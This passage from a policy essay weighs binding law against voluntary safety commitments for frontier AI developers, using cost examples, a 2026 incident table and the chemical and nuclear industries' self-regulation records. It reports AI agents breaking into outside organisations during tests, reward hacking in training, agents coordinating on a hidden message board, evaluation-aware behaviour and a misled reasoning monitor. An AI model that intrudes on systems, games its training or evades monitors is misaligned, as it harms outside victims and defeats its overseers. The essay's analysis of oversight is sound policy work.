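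Some frontier developers are much bigger than this. A company with $50 billion to lose would break even on the measure, and one with $100 billion or more would value it as highly as society does. Google and Meta are worth far more than that. But even a company worth $1 trillion would count only a tenth of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. A rich company can also ignore damage it does not expect to pay for. If it sees a 40% chance of having to pay for the $100 billion harm, the measure is worth only $40 million to it, and it will again refuse.

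That chance may be low, because victims must first notice the harm and then find out who caused it. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and two of the organisations did not notice, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's models, but reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

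These incidents show that a developer's mistakes can harm outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In a test that Anthropic described in September 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In a letter to Meta, whose model had also broken into another organisation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) stressed that the victims had "no knowledge of, or role in" such tests. The harm in these incidents was far below $100 billion, so they don't show how severe the harm to outsiders could be.

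A good reputation is one of the things a company can lose, so the $20 billion already includes it. But executives who dread causing a catastrophe may buy the measure at a loss as a matter of conscience, and the argument then fails for their company. It still holds for any capable developer whose managers consider only money.

The figure of 0.1 points is harder to defend, because nobody can observe whether a measure has cut a risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the true cut were 0.04 points, a law requiring the measure would waste $10 million, and a regulator will often know less than the company does. But the company has to make the same guess, and it then counts only a fifth of the harm, so it will tend to err by spending too little. Uncertainty is a good reason to be careful about which measures a law requires, but it is not a reason to trust the developer's own choice.

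A law also needs a large enough penalty. In the example, the fine for skipping the measure would have to exceed $30 million, even if the authorities were certain to catch the developer. The maximum under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, is $1 million. Legislators cut it from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, but even the higher figure would not have changed the developer's decision.

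### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own models, including records of what the models did in tests and what staff knew at the time. A company can hide some of this evidence or misread it, and people outside the company cannot tell which. Outsiders therefore need someone with the right to examine the evidence and no interest in the result.

After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI searched its records for the cause and found information that Hugging Face could not have discovered from its own servers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents had increasingly learned to cheat during a training run that rewarded some of the cheating. It also reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

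The public learned of the year's incidents in several ways:

| Developer | Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Four break-ins during tests by a contractor | Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth in September |
| Anthropic | Unauthorised actions online during a government test | The UK AI Security Institute reported it on 4 August |
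| Meta | One break-in during a test | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three break-ins in May | Google confirmed them on 18 September, after a press report |

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence against the argument. After OpenAI acknowledged its role, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar cases. It published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where it also encouraged other developers to do the same. Two of the victims had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept those break-ins quiet.

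But Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of records that contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

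Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet and Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. Researchers tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with edited evidence. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning" and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

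A reader of the July account could not have run that experiment. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents. It also admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. So a company can truthfully say it tested a model and still leave the public with a false impression of how the model will behave.

If a company with full access can misread its own model, an inspector may do no better. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Anthropic met a version of it when testing a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning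 led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

But much of what outsiders want to know does not depend on understanding how a model works internally. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and Axios reported that staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. When the company opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board. An investigator with access to emails and duty logs could establish these facts without advances in AI science. The public learned of them in late August from OpenAI's report.

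A legal duty to report incidents would not have brought the news out much sooner, because OpenAI did not identify its agents' link to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July and announced it the next day. For earlier disclosure, a law would have had to make the company monitor its agents more closely. OpenAI now supports such a requirement, and Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the law should require developers to monitor for such behaviour and promptly notify in writing any organisation whose systems their models enter.

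Google's conduct fits the argument better. Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google had contacted the affected organisations but confirmed the break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It may have spent that time investigating. Meta disclosed its incident but would not give NPR (2026) more details of what its model had done. Senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta for a timeline and complete records of the test, and asked whether it had told any federal agency, but a single senator cannot compel a company to answer.

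California already had a law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it did not help. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Legislators had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. That summer the public learned more from companies' voluntary disclosures than from a binding rule, which counts against the view that legal force is enough. The argument supports a right to inspect more than a duty to report.

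Readers also cannot tell from the voluntary disclosures how complete they are. An incident that a company kept secret and its victim never noticed would not appear in the table.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

A developer writes its own frontier safety framework and can rewrite it. If it weakens promises when they become burdensome, they protect the public only while they are easy to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened important parts of their frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

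In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if anyone can get the same help from another.

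Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model that needed its third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers continued. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

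The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sees such changes as part of a pattern. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* states that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that "no external standard stood in the way". This groups open revisions with quiet evasions, although a company that publishes its new policy and its reasons at least lets critics respond.

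Most of the reasons the companies gave concern their rivals. Without rivals, OpenAI's clause would never apply and Anthropic would have no case against pausing alone, so these revisions are better evidence for the argument from competition. The change to Anthropic's security standard is closer to what a developer without rivals might do, because it altered a requirement just before the company had to meet it. The change may have been reasonable, since stopping a skilled insider is very difficult, but Anthropic could make it without anyone else's agreement.

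Companies need some freedom to revise their policies. They wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew much about frontier models, and a law that fixed those early guesses could have required useless work. Revisions can also make a policy stricter. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acted faster than any legislature could have. It delayed its most advanced training runs and isolated the model mainly responsible. By early September it had introduced a compulsory alignment test for its new model, Astra, before wider use inside the company.

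But a law can set minimum safeguards, let developers exceed them, and require a public authority to approve any reduction. The minimum may become outdated and offer less protection, but it would still be no worse than a promise that a company can cancel.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough, "as required per our preparedness framework", but OpenAI wrote that requirement and can amend it. Government testing in the United States has a similar weakness where it relies on companies to submit their models. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, points out that companies can leave the arrangement at any time.

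### Companies that never signed

A pledge applies only to its signatories, and the developers most willing to take risks have the least reason to sign. A law with a compute threshold would cover companies that did not sign the White House voluntary commitments, along with any new company that reached the frontier.

Pledges can also leave out organisations that do part of a developer's work. Irregular built the faulty test environments behind the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but it joined none of the three rounds of promises. According to Sabin, a person familiar with the matter said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. A developer can fix this by contract, and Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. A smaller developer that buys the same service may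 not think to set such requirements.

National laws have gaps too. A country can bar a foreign company from its market, but it can't easily stop people from downloading a model whose weights are already public. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face attack. A binding rule would therefore cover more developers than a pledge does, including reluctant ones at home and foreign ones that want to sell in the country, but it wouldn't cover every developer at the frontier.

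### Who decides how much risk the public bears

A company that keeps every promise still decides what to promise. It might conclude, after careful work, that a 0.2% chance of catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for a better model. The people exposed to that chance would have had no say in the decision, and most would receive only a small part of the benefit.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, has made this case in articles for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026), he examined efforts to regulate frontier AI and the need to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. In an earlier article, *The empty national AI policy framework*, he wrote that "Power does not regulate itself" and asked whether those who hold it or democratic institutions would write the rules for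 AI.

On 16 September, 20 organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, sent a similar demand to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to add stronger rules. They accepted that voluntary agreements had made frontier development more visible, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter cites the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, but gives much less support for its broader claim that experience has proved technology companies unfit to set their own safety rules.

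The companies hardly defend their authority to decide. Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for democratically accountable standards. In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. They also proposed bodies that could certify developers and limit access to systems judged too dangerous. OpenAI wants the requirements to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems. The requirements would therefore fall mainly on OpenAI and its peers, unlike the rules that large companies sometimes welcome and smaller competitors cannot afford.

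A better reply from defenders of voluntary commitments is that voters elected the government that chose the White House Accord over legislation, so the companies operate under a democratic decision, even if it was a decision to leave them alone. Lawfare cites a finding that 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. This only partly answers the defenders, because such a poll does not show which laws people favor, and voters care about other things as well. The critics' best answer is that the government has not set any acceptable level of risk and has left that choice to companies that the public cannot vote out.

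The underlying worry is what political philosophers call domination, one party's power to interfere in other people's lives as it pleases. Rost tests for it by asking whether the people affected can challenge, review and override a decision. He applied this and five other tests to six ways of governing AI, including software that helps US courts sentence offenders. The software fell short because defendants cannot inspect it, even though courts are public institutions. US regulation of medical devices that use AI scored well on accountability because the regulator holds public proceedings and can order recalls. Rost made all the ratings himself and presents the patterns as hypotheses. The patterns suggest that a law gives the public control only if it also gives someone the power to hear objections and act on them.

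### What a legal duty does inside a company

A binding rule could also strengthen safety employees' position within a company, where they compete for money and staff with colleagues whose products bring in revenue. In the earlier example, a safety manager would be asking for $50 million for a measure worth $20 million to the company. If skipping the measure carried a certain fine of $40 million, it would be worth $60 million to the company, and the manager would have the better business case.

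The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies. They found that the work had become more professional and routine, but staff often still lacked the training and organisational support to do it well. Expecting regulation can push companies to build their own capacity before a law takes effect, and they advise policymakers to make use of this.

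Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments, so the review cannot show how much a legal duty adds to a safety team's budget. The studies also covered fairness, privacy and accessibility, and a team checking a hiring tool for bias may face different problems from one trying to contain a frontier model. Deng and colleagues warn against laws that put procedure before real accountability. If a law requires only paperwork, a safety team may get money to write reports but none for better test environments.

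## The case for voluntary measures and for waiting

People often merge two claims against binding rules for AI. One is that governments should regulate frontier models later, when they know more. The other is that they should not regulate them at all, because existing laws, the market and the companies' own promises will do the job better. Both claims draw on much the same premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which safety practices work.
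2. Law is slow to correct.
3. Companies can revise a promise as soon as they learn something new.
4. Early rules cost useful products and research.
5. Rules in one country hand the lead to another.
6. Voluntary practice builds the standards that later law will need.

The premises about ignorance and missing standards can justify delaying binding rules but not refusing them permanently, because both problems are temporary. The premises about slow law and national rivalry could justify waiting for decades, because AI may keep changing faster than statutes and countries may keep competing over it.

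### Later or never

The Cato Institute's analyst is open to a federal AI law, although the institute might seem a natural home for the view that governments should never regulate frontier AI. On 9 October 2026, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) accepted that a federal AI framework could benefit consumers and industry, as long as it overrode the states' separate laws. Four days later, Londoño gave the White House Accord a qualified welcome.

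Cato does not approve of every voluntary measure either. In August the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but the government kept the framework private. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Cato objected in *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* that the White House seemed to have overlooked what the framework was meant to achieve.

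Some people also argue that governments should never introduce new AI rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", under which the government would only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself. They sympathise with much of this but think it assumes that AI will not become extremely powerful. Someone can believe that governments overregulated nuclear reactors without wanting private citizens to own nuclear weapons. An AI system of comparable military importance would also need some public oversight.

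Winter and Bullock give a reason to doubt that assumption in their essay. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released such a model to the public without warning.

### What nobody knows yet

Some of the ignorance that Sunak cited in 2023 remains. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that single models are a poor target for a law. Developers now combine several models with other software, and the dangers of the resulting system depend on that software and the computing power behind it as well as on the models. It is also unclear who would do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed US framework assumes a private industry of safety assessors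 that would have to be built from scratch.

On the day of Sunak's speech, the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) collected reactions from its staff. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, came closest to supporting the argument from ignorance. He said extrapolation often gives results no better than random, and doubted that thinking about long-term risks without data would achieve much. But he wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis, and said regulation might be necessary if the companies refused to share their records.

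Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the argument for waiting. He called the claim that too little was known about AI "overly bleak", given the research on how AI works and what harm it does. He also feared that waiting would let the companies decide what could be regulated. As counterexamples, he cited discrimination law and the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which set out what society wanted to protect well before modern AI existed.

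Those examples work because lawmakers could state the goal without understanding the technology. The same is true of severe harm up to a point. Legislators know they do not want a model to help someone make a pathogen, but they have no test that reliably shows whether it can, and a statute that required one particular test might falsely reassure people for years. So lawmakers' ignorance is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weak argument against a duty to look for dangers and act on them.

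If nobody knows which safety practices work, the case for voluntary measures is also weaker, because the developers don't know either. Their promise to follow those practices would protect the public no better than a law requiring them. The same uncertainty would be as much a reason to want slower releases as to want fewer laws.

### Slow laws and quick promises

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 US statute on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They contrast it with the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which they think looks better in hindsight.

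California came close to repeating the mistake with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

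However, this outdated threshold would have made the law too narrow, not too strict. The bill's duties would not have applied to DeepSeek's model, and no developer would have lost a product because of the error. An obsolete law can hold back a technology, but it can also stop having any effect, which leaves the public roughly where it was without a law.

Legislators can also let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition. Winter and Bullock favour this, though they accept that an agency answers less directly to voters. They suspect that California's legislators added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that an official could not later extend the law to them. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can amend the annexes but not the core definitions. Legislators can also write rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, or that require companies to manage a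 risk but let them choose how.

Voluntary commitments are quicker to change than laws, as OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack showed, but whether this is an advantage depends on why a company changes them. New evidence about a danger is a good reason to revise a safety policy, and a competitor's launch date usually is not, but outsiders see the same revised document in both cases. A law that lets a company choose its methods and gives an authority access to its reasons for changing them would keep most of the speed.

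### The price of early rules

In an opinion article for the *Washington Examiner*, Londoño warned against rigid rules that could smother AI "before its benefits are fully understood". The harm from such rules can be very large, but it is hard to see because people don't miss a medicine that no company ever developed. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation made nuclear energy too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear power would have prevented. If they are right, rules meant to protect people from reactors caused far more deaths than they prevented.

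In theoretical models of AI races, too, a penalty on all risk-taking can suppress risks worth taking. Governments cannot avoid the burden of regulation by regulating the uses of AI instead of AI models. The Carnegie Endowment's paper argues that rules on use are often more burdensome, because they raise costs for every business that adopts AI and so reduce demand for AI models.

The burden a rule places on companies depends heavily on what it requires. The Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed detailed regulations to implement the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to email the government once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but none of the companies that the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. A licence modelled on nuclear regulation would be much more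 burdensome.

However, rules that are cheap to follow tend to do less, and this one would not have kept a dangerous model off the market. The premise about cost therefore holds best for the rules that would protect people most, and a government has to decide how much protection is worth the cost. Some opponents also fear that large firms would capture the regulator and use it against smaller firms. This objection applies mainly to licences.

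### The lead over China

The Trump administration's main argument against regulation is that the United States must stay ahead of China. State of Brand's *Trump Was Hours Away From the First Real AI Regulation* reports that the president called off the signing of an executive order on frontier AI a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and that it might weaken the country's lead over China. After the meeting that produced the Accord, Duball reported that the country would continue to rely on self-regulation.

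The order that Trump rejected would have set up a voluntary framework for developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 90 days before release. Lawfare later reported that the order he signed in June 2026 shortened this to at most 30 days. If a voluntary scheme can endanger the lead, the argument counts against voluntary restraint as well as law, and someone could also raise it against the audits in the Accord.

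The argument succeeds only if a rule would slow American developers enough to matter, Chinese developers would not face a similar delay, and losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent. A long pause in training would meet the first condition, but an occasional report to the Commerce Department would not. A requirement to guard model weights might even help preserve the lead, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without paying to develop it.

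China's developers also face rules, although these exempt models that a company uses only internally. Matthias Holweg, another of the Oxford respondents, said that companies prefer one global standard to a different one in each country. He expected the EU's rules to become that standard and thought Britain's choice largely irrelevant. If companies do follow the rules of the strictest large market, those rules also burden the foreign firms that sell there.

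Whether losing the lead would be worse than suffering the harm is much harder to settle. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term danger of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. This is a serious objection to a national ban or an open-ended pause, but it has little bearing on whether an American company should have to contain its agents during a test.

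### Standards that begin as voluntary practice

Laws on frontier AI have grown out of voluntary practice. Winter and Bullock observe that the safety laws of California and New York essentially require developers to publish documents like the frameworks they were already producing voluntarily. The legislators could copy an existing practice and see that companies were able to follow it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments and the companies' cooperation with government testers among the "building blocks" of a future federal system.

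Companies may write weak standards, though, and these may then become law. This happened in offshore drilling, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the blowout that killed eleven workers in 2010. The American Petroleum Institute was both the oil industry's main lobbyist and the author of its safety standards, many of which the Interior Department adopted as regulations. An industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already achieve. At the time of the blowout, federal rules included no meaningful requirements for cementing a deepwater well or testing whether it was sealed.

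The Petroleum Institute also resisted requiring every company to have a complete safety management system, and preferred voluntary practices. Britain had introduced such a requirement almost two decades before the United States did. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. Other differences between the two regions may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to attribute to the nature of the work.

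The Accord's signatories have also agreed to develop standards together. Their work could save a future regulator years, as long as someone other than the companies decides whether the standards are good enough.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a problem behind most of these premises. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing course has become slow and expensive.

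Supporters of early rules cite the harm that acting late can cause, while supporters of waiting point out how little is known early on. The dilemma includes both problems, so it can't settle the dispute. The right timing depends on how fast knowledge grows compared with how fast the harm becomes unavoidable.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, and nobody acts, the harm will be 40 units. A rule would cause 10 units of losses in products and research, and would prevent all the harm if the government adopted it now.

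| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 10 |
| Never adopt it | 30% × 40 = 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and adopt the rule only if needed; a quarter of the harm is by then unavoidable | 30% × (10 + 10) = 6 |
| The same, but three quarters of the harm is unavoidable | 30% × (10 + 30) = 12 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and then adopt the rule anyway; a quarter of the harm is unavoidable | 10 + 30% × 10 = 13 |

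Waiting is the best choice if less than about 58% of the harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime, but it is the worst choice in the table if nobody learns anything in that time. The case for regulating later therefore depends on gathering evidence now, and companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models.

Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are also hard to change once officials and companies have built their work around them, so a bad early rule can be as hard to remove as a bad technology. In the example, this would raise the cost of acting now above 10.

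Their own proposal is a form of waiting meant to avoid the dilemma. Governments would hold off on heavy restrictions for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will start too late. They want developers to report to government and publish information about their models, and employees who reveal serious risks to have legal protection. Independent audits would come later.

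Most of these are binding duties, so the best-developed case for regulating later is also a case for some law immediately, and it does not support relying on promises alone. It also leaves unclear when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock would act once it becomes clear that a risk is intolerable, but people who disagree about the danger today may also disagree about when that has become clear.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

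Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who also replied to Sunak, said the history of car safety shows that no industry can regulate itself. Other industries have a more mixed record. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful example because researchers could measure what its members did.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt them. Companies had to work on reducing waste, but the codes set no targets for it. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

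King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that federal law required from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

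Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they seem to have improved more slowly afterwards. The second result lost its statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than non-members. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report progress while lagging behind companies that had not joined.

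Firms that join such a programme may differ from the rest in ways that distort the comparison, perhaps because they find pollution harder to reduce and join to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that would make a firm join without directly affecting pollution at the plant studied. An earlier draft of their paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions.

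The data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain because the draft, which used a smaller sample and a different measure, found increases of 7 to 9% in some calculations and no clear effect in others. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

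The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would have saved $180 million a year.

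A plausible explanation is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while pollution mostly hurts other people. A voluntary programme can teach companies how to avoid harm they already want to avoid. AI developers may likewise work hard to stop embarrassing break-ins by their agents but do less about dangers that nobody would trace back to them.

From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. This suggests that adding an outside auditor, as the Accord does, will not automatically make a voluntary scheme work better. It doesn't prove that certification was useless, and the study did not measure pollution.

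### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island earlier that year. INPO is probably the best example of successful self-regulation in a dangerous industry. The Deepwater Horizon commission examined it as a possible model for oil drilling and described how it worked in 2010.

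INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, studied a site's records for two weeks and then spent two weeks there. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which helped it avoid the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors. It gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

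Insurance added a financial penalty. The utilities' mutual insurer could see the grades and charged well-run sites less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer equally good oversight, and it risked losing its coverage. No company had ever left. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also required every operator to contribute after a major accident at any plant. As Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI, this gave each operator a strong reason to monitor the others.

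The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could close a plant, backed up INPO. INPO kept its grades confidential but told the NRC about serious problems. From 1984 its inspectors reported repeated safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on duty, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

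INPO had power over its members because its inspectors knew what to look for, rival executives saw the inspection results, insurers considered them when setting premiums, and the NRC could act when persuasion failed. Even so, some members challenged its authority during its first five years, according to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell sharply over three decades, but nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO and how much to the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

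INPO's record can't show that an industry needs no public regulator, because the nuclear industry always had one. Soon after INPO was founded, *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, proposed abolishing the NRC and leaving safety to insurers and a body like INPO. The government never tried this, but it did try something similar with investment banks in 2004, when the US financial markets regulator let the largest ones assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

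### Which conditions the AI industry meets

| Condition that helped INPO | The AI industry in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few companies | Met: roughly five developers work at the frontier |
| An accident at one company hurts the rest | Partly met: the incidents of 2026 led to a joint agreement, but customers can still switch to a rival |
| Little competition on price or speed | Not met |
| Stable technology at known sites | Not met |
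| Expert inspectors from outside the company | Partly met: Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators, on terms that each company negotiated |
| Rivals see the results | Not met: under the Accord, reports go to each company's own board |
| Insurers charge according to the results | Not met |
| A public regulator can shut down an operation | Partly met: the EU has a supervisory authority, while the United States has no equivalent of the NRC |

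Developers could change some of this quickly, for instance by agreeing to show one another their audit results, although they might worry about competition law and trade secrets. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator raised the trade secrets problem when the commission proposed an oil industry version of INPO, because drilling methods vary more between companies than reactors do. AI developers guard their methods at least as closely as oil companies do.

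Insurance will take longer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies and lack data on the frequency and size of losses. Without such data, an insurer cannot offer a careful developer a lower premium, even if an auditor has given the developer an excellent grade.

Of the conditions that help self-regulation work, a lack of direct competition is the one AI developers are least able to create for themselves. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate, regulated markets, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers. An AI developer that lent out its engineers would be helping a direct competitor.

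King has since concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. A government can maintain that threat by saying it will regulate if promises fail, but ruling out regulation altogether removes one of the main reasons for companies to keep their word.

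## Mandatory disclosure and enforceable safety standards

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the year's fullest proposal for replacing voluntary commitments with law. Published in July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, it called for developers to disclose what they were building and to meet safety standards that a government could enforce. Its 24 contributors included academics, lawyers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that require much of the disclosure, but only the EU has gone far towards enforceable standards.

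### Why frontier models need their own rules

Many AI rules depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring or policing. Anderljung and colleagues argue that these rules miss some of the most serious dangers of frontier models, for three reasons.

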